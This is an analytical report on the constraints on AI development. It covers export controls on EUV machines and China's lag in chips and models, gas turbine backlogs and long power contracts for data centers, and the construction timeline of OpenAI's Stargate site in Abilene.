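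Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The estimate assumes Huawei can also use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The missing EUV machines therefore do not explain the whole gap. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could supply all the Ascend dies Huawei needed with at most 20,000 wafers a month, well within its capacity. The lack of EUV makes each chip weaker, and the machines are also useful for making advanced memory, but the controls on memory seem to limit production more directly in 2026.

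### China's attempt to build its own machines

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. Former ASML engineers built it, some working under false names, with parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought second-hand through intermediaries. Its main weakness is the optics. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

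*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a second effort, by the start-up Langdao Silex, which has shown a prototype light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype's reported performance is far below what a fab needs, and the outside experts Jo consulted doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

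Those who doubted China's progress on DUV, though, may have been too confident. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project expected China to make immersion machines at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. A month later, news came that a state-backed Shanghai company had started mass production, with the first units due that year at SMIC and two other chipmakers. The news rests on two unnamed sources, and Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial deployment, still well short of commercial scale. EUV is also a much harder technology. Still, the DUV forecast looked doubtful within weeks, which is a reason to be less confident in forecasts that look a decade ahead.

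### How far Chinese models lag

The best Chinese and American models are months apart, though the number of months depends on the measure. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese developers release many of their best models this way.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
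| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American models, same index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, overall | about 6 months |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks. Its four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of where their developers are based. Alibaba, for instance, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, so the index counts it as both Chinese and closed. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models are improving fast enough that a few months can make a considerable difference in ability.

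The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on hacking and related skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, does about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 gets about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns against extending these results to other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skill made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026.

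AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts more weight on tests that developers have not seen. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI found a lag of about eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics test, against GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on a private software test, against 78%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private testers may have exaggerated the gap, because they run open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep their test data, and such hosts can degrade the models. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own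 cloud servers.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the strongest American models on cyber tasks. It reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while they reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

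This evidence best supports a lag of four to eight months, with the private tests pointing to the upper end. All these comparisons use release dates, so they leave out anything companies on either side have built but not released.

### Why the model gap is smaller than the hardware gap

Part of the answer is that the 4% figure compares one year's production at two companies. It does not measure the computing power available to Chinese developers, some of which comes from chips they imported in earlier years. Nvidia sold about a million H20s to China in 2024, according to a report reposted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. TSMC made those chips with ASML's EUV machines. While Chinese companies could buy H20s, the ban kept EUV machines out of China but not the chips made with them.

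Smuggled and rented chips add to China's computing power. The controls mainly govern where chips go, so a Chinese developer can in principle rent Nvidia chips in a data center abroad. Smugglers and renters have little reason to publish figures, so any estimate of how much computing power China gains this way is very uncertain.

A capable model also takes fewer chips to train than the headlines about data centers suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If a training run achieves 40% of that:

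5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds in a month) ≈ 5,600 H100s for one month

The H20 has less than a fifth of an H100's computing power, but a million of them would still provide far more than this amount. That amount leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use more compute than the final run. Even so, a country can be very short of chips and still have enough for several runs of this size.

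Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for that model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, since safeguards on American companies' public models block many hacking requests, leaving outsiders without those answers to train on. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese developers depend indirectly on American compute, and they would find it easier to follow American models closely than to overtake them.

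The chip shortage may limit how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than it limits the quality of its best model. A training run ends, but serving a popular model takes chips for as long as customers use it. Releasing a model openly eases the problem because users elsewhere can run it on hardware the developer does not have to supply. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud. A limit on serving users would explain how a developer with few chips can rank near the top on benchmarks and still have a small share of the world's AI use, though benchmark scores cannot confirm this.

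Imports and the modest size of individual training runs are probably the main reasons the gap was small up to 2025. They also make the ban a less decisive test. The ban's full effect on AI depends on China having to rely on its own fabs, which began only when Nvidia's sales stopped and Huawei's stock of TSMC dies ran down. Models trained mainly on chips made by SMIC will be better evidence and may show a wider gap.

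### The case for the ban and the case against it

One piece of evidence that the ban worked is that China has no EUV machine in production seven years after the licence lapsed. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress and constrained Huawei's output of advanced chips. The timing helped, because the licence expired in the year that the first commercial EUV chips appeared, when SMIC could have begun learning the technology only slightly later than TSMC. A delivered machine would also have given Chinese engineers a complete original to copy. Another piece of evidence is that every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

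The argument against the ban is that it pushed China to do without foreign suppliers. China's drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan ($420,000), began in 2019. One person on the project said China wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains". The controls on AI chips then removed Nvidia from Huawei's home market, where Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue in a year. If Chinese immersion machines work well in the fabs that receive them, the United States and the Netherlands will also lose some of the leverage they have from being able to withhold these older tools.

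China would have tried to build its own machines even without the ban. Alper and colleagues describe catching up in chipmaking as already a national priority in January 2020, backed by tens of billions of dollars. Washington also blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so the timing of the recruitment drive doesn't show that the EUV ban caused it. But the ban gave Chinese fabs more reason to accept a poor domestic machine, because they couldn't buy the best one.

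The two cases are compatible. The ban delayed China's access to the most advanced chips, by more than a decade if China's own EUV machine arrives in 2030 or later. It probably also brought forward the day when China can make such chips without foreign help. Which effect matters more depends on when the most consequential AI systems appear, and if they appear before 2030, the delay matters more.

The evidence so far counts against the strong claim, because China's lag in cyber skills narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 even though the restriction held. The evidence fits the weak claim better, since China's developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips but have still had real choices about what to build.

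### The four questions

The Dutch government decided on the ban in mid-2019. From about 2020, as leading companies moved to EUV, the ban affected which chips SMIC could make. It began to have a strong effect on China's AI developers only around 2025, when they could no longer buy Nvidia's chips instead.

Like TSMC's restraint in 2023 and 2024, the refusal is not a commitment. The Netherlands could issue a licence at any time, which would cause a quarrel with Washington but incur no contractual penalty. The refusal's effects would take longer to undo. Epoch AI estimates that a major fab upgrade takes two years, so a licence granted in October 2026 would lead to chips in late 2028 at the earliest, and SMIC would have to learn to use the machine. A licence would also not undo the work in Shenzhen.

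TSMC, Samsung and Intel could use the EUV machines that China did not get, so the ban did not leave the machines idle. It cost ASML little at first, and the company expected sales of older equipment to increase its total sales in China in 2020. The DUV machines in Chinese fabs are just as flexible, since SMIC can use them to make phone chips or AI chips.

The ban left many decisions open. Chinese companies still chose how to divide SMIC's wafers, which models to train and whether to release the weights. American officials repeatedly had to make decisions about AI chips, memory and servicing, and could reverse them much faster than anyone can build a fab. They are still deciding about DUV machines. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to curb ASML's sales because the company planned to begin shipping some of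 its DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

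## Gas turbine reservations and long power contracts

Developers in the United States increasingly plan to power AI data centers with natural gas. Data centers can wait years for a connection to the grid, and operators of large sites turned to gas because of these waits, according to UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. A gas turbine burns the fuel to spin a generator. In the most efficient plants, called combined-cycle plants, the exhaust heat also makes steam for a second turbine. Few companies can make the largest turbines, so developers who avoid the wait for the grid usually have to wait for turbines instead.

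### From reservation to running plant

A buyer usually starts by reserving a slot. GE Vernova, the American company whose queue is the best documented, does not count a reservation as an order. Customers must first take steps such as choosing a site and obtaining permits, according to Bloomberg's *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025). On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said customers also need a gas pipeline and a contractor that can build the plant on schedule. Chief executive Scott Strazik said the speed at which customers sign up contractors affects how quickly reservations become orders.

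Once the order is firm, the factory needs castings and forgings from its own suppliers. In July 2026 Strazik could see the parts due in 2027 for the turbines the company will ship in 2028.

After shipping, a heavy-duty turbine, the large kind that runs around the clock, can need another 18 months of work on site before it supplies power. Strazik expects customers to bring the machines shipped in 2030 and 2031 into service in 2032 and 2033. Smaller turbines based on jet engines, known as aeroderivatives, can be ready about six months after shipping, and some customers buy them to supply power while they wait. A customer late in the queue may therefore have some power years earlier, though from less efficient machines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 heavy-duty units in the second quarter of 2026.

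### When 116 gigawatts would be delivered

In May 2025 GE Vernova had 50 gigawatts (GW) of turbine orders and reservations, with 29 GW in orders and 21 GW in reservations, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says*. The total reached 62 GW in the third quarter (GE Vernova, 2025) and 83 GW by the end of the year. By the end of June 2026 it was 116 GW, with 53 GW in orders and 63 GW in reservations.

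Most of the recent growth in GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog consists of reservations. *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026) reports that customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter. Reservations still rose from 56 to 63 GW, so customers must have made about 17 GW of new ones that quarter.

GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in that quarter. At that rate it would need almost ten years to deliver 116 GW, so the delivery date depends on its plan to expand. The company intends to produce 5 GW a quarter from the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It expects to ship at least 30 GW in the six quarters to the end of 2027, which implies 20 GW for 2027. It gave no figure for 2029, so the table uses 27 GW, halfway between its plans for 2028 and 2030.

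| Period | Planned output in GW | Total delivered since June 2026 in GW |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 30 |
| 2028 | 24 | 54 |
| 2029 | 27 (assumed) | 81 |
| 2030 | 30 | 111 |
| 2031 | 5 of a possible 30 | 116 |

On this schedule GE Vernova would ship the last of the 116 GW around the end of February 2031. The assumed output for 2029 has little effect on that date, which would move to April if output stayed at 24 GW that year and to late January if it rose to 30 GW. If the company missed its later targets and stayed at 20 GW a year, it would not finish until the spring of 2032. If it shipped the 53 GW of firm orders first, they would take up its production until about the end of 2028.

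GE Vernova's customers have kept signing contracts, and its queue stood at 122 GW after the third quarter, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). In December Strazik forecast a queue of more than 130 GW at the end of 2026 and at least 150 GW at the end of 2027, about 90 GW of it in orders, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. If output stays at 30 GW a year after 2030, clearing a queue of 150 GW would take until about April 2033. That would be more than five years from the end of 2027, compared with under five years for the queue in mid-2026.

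That seems to conflict with a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expected lead times to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites this forecast and an estimate that the average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. Both could be right if other manufacturers expand faster than GE Vernova, or if its customers are reserving earlier than they need to.

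Other manufacturers also have long queues. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power's regional head, Javier Cavada, says the company was signing contracts in mid-2026 for delivery between 2031 and 2034. He puts annual demand at more than 100 GW, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic.

GE Vernova is responding to demand for turbines somewhat as TSMC did to demand for chips. It is adding machines inside its existing factories and has no plans for a major new factory. The company expects to need some of the extra capacity in the mid-2030s to service the turbines it is selling now, because its largest models need a major overhaul every four years. That work would continue even if new orders stopped. Buyers carry much of the remaining risk because their down payments cover the cost of the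 expansion.

### How much of the queue is for data centers

Data centers account for a minority of the queue, though the exact share is uncertain. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that about a third of GE Vernova's turbines were for data centers. Axios applied the same fraction only to the 21 GW of reservations, which would put the data center share at about 7 GW. The smaller figure fits better with how Eric Gray, who runs the company's gas power business, described data centers: "one of the smaller slivers" of demand.

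By July 2026 GE Vernova put data centers' share at about 20%. If this is a share of capacity, data centers had about 23 GW of the 116 GW, more than three times the 7 GW of the year before. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* instead treats the 20% as a share of the company's roughly 100 gas customers. Strazik's wording on the July call allows either reading.

Either way, the share probably understates how much of the demand comes from AI. A utility that buys turbines to supply a new data center would normally count as a traditional customer, as with Entergy's plants for Meta in Louisiana. But traditional customers also include utilities in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which would still want turbines if AI companies stopped buying.

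### What SoftBank lost by changing its plans

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's main backers, is a rare case where the price of giving up places in the turbine queue is public. It began reserving turbines in about late 2024 and eventually held more than 13 GW, roughly 50% more than it needed, according to UA.News. Peter Gardett, chief executive of Noreva, told TechCrunch that SoftBank's energy subsidiary had no other way to get equipment sooner.

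On 10 November 2026 SoftBank recorded a loss of 597.2 billion yen ($3.73 billion) on U.S. power generation equipment. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) divides the loss into 457.0 billion yen of advances that suppliers will not refund and 140.2 billion yen for contract changes and settlements. SoftBank had paid 1.5 trillion yen by the end of September, so it wrote off about 40% of its payments. It may recover up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment.

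If 13 GW was 50% more than SoftBank needed, it needed about 8.7 GW and had 4.3 GW to spare. Dividing the $3.73 billion loss by that surplus gives roughly $0.9 billion per gigawatt. SoftBank's planned gas plant in Ohio would cost $33 billion for 9.2 GW, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt, so giving up a gigawatt cost about a quarter as much as building one. This estimate assumes that SoftBank gave up exactly its surplus and that the whole loss relates to turbines.

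SoftBank appears to have given up only part of its 13 GW, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* suggests it gave up all of it. In December, Strazik described a contract with SoftBank for the Ohio site that covers slightly less than 8 GW, with deliveries picking up in 2028 and 2029. According to Reuters, GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the contract's cash value, so SoftBank has a strong reason to go through with the purchase.

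SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that the company had hurried to secure equipment and had then decided on a thorough reassessment. Lee, in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*, connects the new strategy with the American midterm elections, in which candidates opposed to data centers did well. But the election can hardly be the main cause, because the loss was for the six months that ended on 30 September, before the vote. SoftBank bought early, learned more, and lost money because it had bought too much, as the theory of investment under uncertainty would predict for a company that feared losing its place.

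SoftBank's retreat did not noticeably reduce demand for turbines. Within a month, GE Vernova raised its forecast of new gas contracts for the fourth quarter from at least 13 GW to between 15 and 20 GW. With so many buyers waiting, a manufacturer can keep the deposit of a buyer who withdraws and sell the slot again, probably at a higher price. Reservations determine who gets turbines and when, but the number available depends on factory capacity.

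### A reactor in Pennsylvania and gas plants in Louisiana

Some technology companies sign long contracts for electricity and leave the power company to provide the equipment. Microsoft and Meta have each signed such a contract, and the two contracts differ most in who bears the loss if AI needs less power than expected.

| | Microsoft and Constellation | Meta and Entergy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | One restarted nuclear reactor | Three new gas plants |
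| Capacity | 835 MW | 2,262 MW |
| Decision | Contract announced in September 2024 | Regulator's approval in August 2025 |
| Expected start | 2027, originally 2028 | 2028 and 2029 |
| Length of contract | 20 years | 15 years |
| Expected life of plant | Until at least 2054, if the regulator extends the licence | 30 years or more |

Constellation, the largest owner of nuclear plants in the United States, closed Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2, next to it. Microsoft will buy the restarted reactor's output for 20 years under a power purchase agreement. Constellation budgeted $1.6 billion for the restart, and the US Department of Energy lent it $1 billion in November 2025. A restart takes about three years, much less than building a new reactor, because the expensive structures already exist. Few other closed reactors are in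 good enough condition to restart.

The two companies announced neither the price nor the terms for leaving early, but the structure of the deal shows that Microsoft carries most of the risk. The reactor will feed the regional grid, and Microsoft will count the power against what its data centers across the region use, so closing one data center would not end the contract. Microsoft would normally still owe the agreed price, though it could sell the power to someone else.

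What that would cost depends on the gap between the contract price and the market price. A reactor of 835 MW that runs 90% of the time produces:

835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year

Suppose, to use round numbers, that Microsoft pays $100 per megawatt-hour and could resell at $50. It would lose about $330 million a year, a small amount for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers. If the market price rose above $100, it would make money by reselling power it did not need.

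After 20 years, the risk of an unwanted reactor passes to Constellation. Pennsylvania lets power companies compete, so Constellation cannot simply add the reactor's cost to households' bills. Its shareholders would bear the loss, and the federal government would share it only if Constellation failed to repay the loan.

Entergy Louisiana is a monopoly utility that recovers the cost of its plants from its customers at rates set by the Louisiana Public Service Commission. Meta's Hyperion data center needed more electricity than Entergy could spare, so the utility proposed three combined-cycle plants at a cost of about $3.2 billion. The commissioners approved them four to one.

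Meta covers the cost of the plants during the 15-year contract through minimum charges, which it owes even if it uses little power. If it leaves early, it owes a termination payment, whose amount is confidential. These terms resemble a take-or-pay contract and protect Entergy's other customers from an early closure.

Long power contracts give a utility's other customers less protection once the contracts end. If Entergy spreads the plants' $3.2 billion cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will still be unpaid when its contract with Meta ends. Meta may renew, or another large customer may take its place. Otherwise, Entergy's remaining customers will pay for plants it built for a data center. This was a central objection of the consumer groups that opposed the deal. They also objected that ordinary customers would share the cost of a transmission line, about $550 million.

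Meta can leave the building more easily than it can leave the power contract. In October 2025 it put Hyperion into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and it leases the site back for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years, and may have to pay under that guarantee if it leaves. The project combines a four-year lease, a 15-year power contract and plants that should last 30 years or more.

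Entergy gained by deciding early. Its plants work out to about $1,400 per kilowatt, compared with $3,600 for SoftBank's in Ohio. The projects differ in scope, but prices have also risen steeply. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that average prices had gone from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Why a power plant outlasts the chips

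Companies typically expect AI chips to be useful for about five or six years. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so at a site with limited power the owner eventually earns more by replacing old chips than by running them. Turbines and reactors improve slowly, and a new model does not make an old one uneconomic in the same way. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island started in 1974 and could still be running in 2054.

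Over Meta's 15-year contract, Hyperion would therefore need two or three sets of chips. Meta will choose the first set before or around the opening and the later ones in the 2030s and 2040s, when it will know far more about what AI is worth. The power contract gives Meta a reason to continue, because refilling the building with new chips is cheaper than starting again elsewhere, but it does not require Meta to use the power for AI.

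Other customers can use the electricity if the plant is connected to the grid. The reactor in Pennsylvania supplied homes and factories for 45 years before it closed, and the Louisiana plants will belong to a utility with over a million customers. A gas plant that supplies only one data center is harder to reuse. If the data center closes, the owner must either obtain a grid connection, which it built the plant to avoid needing, or sell the turbines and move them.

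### Is power the limit on AI?

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues expect that power will not stop the growth of compute this decade. AI companies can pay more for electricity than almost any other buyer, because a gigawatt data center full of chips costs tens of billions of dollars, while even SoftBank's expensive gas plant costs $3.6 billion per gigawatt. A developer would rather overpay for power than leave the chips idle. More efficient chips also let compute grow faster than the electricity supply.

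Cavada disagrees about how much money can do. He told S&P Global that "the bottleneck is the capacity," meaning the whole turbine supply chain rather than demand or capital. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings for them. A lack of grid approval can also stop a project that has money and equipment, as the 2026 pause on grid connections in Texas showed. The cloud companies, however, told TSMC's C.C. Wei that silicon was their bottleneck.

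These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different places and times. A company can be short of power in one region and short of chips everywhere else. When one site waits two years for electricity, its chips can go to another site, and the world's total compute keeps growing. A serious worldwide power shortage would leave large numbers of finished chips in storage. Wei's staff, who check the racks for this, had not reported such a stockpile by July 2026.

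Developers also have alternatives to large turbines. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, according to Noble. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics told TechCrunch that most data centers might do better with a smaller grid connection and large batteries, which would cover peaks in demand and the hours when the utility asks them to cut back. Each alternative has its own costs and waiting time, but together they make it unlikely that a shortage of large turbines will halt the whole build-out.

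Bengio and colleagues' expectation is therefore probably right for this decade, but it depends on decisions companies have already made. GE Vernova expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its output through 2030. If AI companies discovered in 2027 that they wanted twice as much power by 2030, they could not get it from newly ordered heavy-duty turbines. They would have to take slots from other buyers, use the substitutes or find existing power plants. After 2030, power could become a tighter limit, depending on how much capacity the manufacturers decide to add over the next two years.

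SoftBank's loss is also evidence against the simplest version of Cavada's argument. SoftBank had secured more turbines than almost anyone but gave some of them up, so it was limited by its own plans and finances.

### The four questions

SoftBank began reserving turbines around late 2024, and most of the machines for Ohio should arrive in 2028 and 2029. Work on site will take up to 18 months, so full power will come four to six years after the first payments. Microsoft's contract should take effect after about three years, and Meta's in stages after three to five.

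Withdrawing costs more as a project progresses. A company that gives up a reservation loses its advance payment, and one with a firm order may have paid half the price before delivery. Meta would owe a termination payment, while Microsoft could probably limit its losses by reselling the power. None of these sums would ruin the largest technology companies, but they would hurt a smaller developer much more. SoftBank's write-down made up more than half of its $7.1 billion loss for the quarter.

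Utilities around the world could use the turbines, and anyone on the grid could use the electricity from the reactor or the Louisiana plants. The commitments therefore bind the power system more than AI. If AI companies cut back, most of the plants will still run, perhaps in place of older ones, and utilities' customers may pay for some that nobody needs.

The contracts don't determine which chips will use the power or which models those chips will train. Even the company using the power can change, since a tenant can leave Hyperion while the plants stay. The location is harder to change, because once Entergy has built a plant and its transmission lines in northern Louisiana, moving the project to Texas or Ohio would mean joining the queue again.

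## The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026, at a data center outside Abilene, a city of 129,000 people about 180 miles west of Dallas. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend as much as $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Builders began clearing the land 27 months before the model came out and almost eight months before the companies announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025.

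### What each company does

Lancium, a Houston-area energy company, provides the land, the grid connection and the electrical works. Crusoe, which used to mine bitcoin with waste gas from oil wells, designs, builds and manages the data center. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised it, Crusoe pays for the eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and Blue Owl, the investment firm that is also Meta's partner at Hyperion.

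Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips that it owns, and sells the computing power to OpenAI, which decides what to run. SoftBank handles Stargate's finances. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) reports that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put his company's costs at about $12 billion, excluding the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates a capital cost of $31.2 billion for the whole campus, so the chips and servers probably account for more than half of that total.

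### Who was going to use it

The plan for the site is older than the boom in AI data centers. In 2021 Lancium had approval for Project Artemis, a campus of about 800 acres with 200 MW of power and room for 1 GW, according to Data Center Dynamics. Lancium expected cryptocurrency miners to use it. The company wanted customers who could go wherever wind and solar power were plentiful, and its president, Ali Fenn, said in a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW that only bitcoin mining met that requirement in 2018. The site's 200 MW substation dates from 2022, and an expansion in 2024 gave it enough capacity for the first two AI buildings.

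Elon Musk's xAI was the first AI developer to consider Abilene. Musk discussed a design for the site with Oracle and Crusoe under the code name Project Ludicrous, then chose to build his own data center in Memphis. Data Center Dynamics attributes the break to xAI's demands on timing and to Oracle's doubts about the power supply at the location xAI preferred. Sam Altman of OpenAI stepped in, and Oracle and Crusoe developed the site for OpenAI from June 2024, according to three people who worked on the deal, quoted in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*.

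At first, Crusoe was to lease the building to Oracle, which would rent the chips to Microsoft, which would pass them on to OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the two companies changed their contract so that OpenAI could buy from others. Crusoe did not name a tenant in its announcement on 18 July 2024 (Crusoe, 2024).

Companies arranged Abilene's land and first grid connection before they knew who the tenant would be, so those commitments cannot have been decisions about the tenant's models. The case is less clear for the buildings, because Crusoe began clearing the land on 31 May 2024, within weeks of the switch from xAI to OpenAI. A tenant was probably in place by October, since Paul Hastings (2024), another of Crusoe's law firms, called the first two buildings "build-to-suit", meaning built to a particular tenant's requirements. Construction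 of the other six began after the Stargate announcement, when everyone involved expected OpenAI to use them.

The change of tenant probably made little difference to what Crusoe built. Oracle wanted the site for 100,000 advanced chips for OpenAI, and xAI was planning a cluster of the same size in Memphis. So in mid-2024, Crusoe and Oracle were deciding that some leading AI developer would have a very large cluster in West Texas about two years later, but they had no say in what that developer would train on it.

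### From cleared land to a released model

| Date | Step | Months since land clearing began | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025 | The companies announce Stargate | 8 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe announces work on six more buildings | 10 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first Nvidia racks | about 13 | few |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 runs fully | 16 | 127,000 |
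| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 runs fully | 19 | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 run | 24 | 509,000 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 509,000 to 764,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle reports that it has delivered six buildings | 27 | 764,000 |
| 20 November 2026 | Oracle calls the campus nearly complete | 30 | up to 1,019,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the dates for the individual buildings from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, and its estimates could be wrong by weeks. They are sometimes later than the companies' own dates. Crusoe said at the end of September 2025 that two buildings were live (RCR Wireless, *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*, 2025), but a satellite image from that week shows trucks and construction equipment still at the second.

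Outsiders can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's working capacity in April 2026 at 0.6 GW, because four buildings looked finished from above. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW. (Oracle's figure covers only the servers, while Epoch AI's is facility power, which includes cooling. For the whole campus the two figures are 824 MW and about 1.2 GW.)

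The work ran behind its original schedule. Crusoe (2025) expected to connect the first two buildings to power in the first half of 2025 and to complete the other six in mid-2026. Building 1 was fully running about three months after the first target date, and Building 2 about six months after it. Part of that gap exists because a building has power before all its chips work. The last two buildings were at least four months behind. Even so, 30 months is within the two to three years that Epoch AI estimates for data centers of this cost.

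### The training run and where else it could have happened

OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, at its Stargate site in Texas. It says this was its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Oracle says the site was Abilene, CNA reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also put the number of GPUs at about 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. All three companies benefit from publicity about the run's size, and no outsider has confirmed the number, but it is consistent with the site's capacity.

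Each building has room for up to 50,000 of these GPUs. A run on slightly more than 100,000 would have filled the first two buildings and perhaps used part of a third, so it could not have reached full size before late December 2025. That left a little over eight months for training, safety tests and release. In March 2026 Altman said OpenAI was "right now" training a model in Abilene that he thought would be the world's best. *GPT 6*, a log of statements about the model, suggests he meant Astra. He may instead have meant GPT-5.5, which came out in April. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*, OpenAI trained that model at Abilene too.

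The mid-2024 decision therefore affected timing. If Crusoe had started six months later and built at the same speed, Building 2 would have been ready in late June 2026. After eight more months of work, a model from a training run of this size would have been ready in early March 2027.

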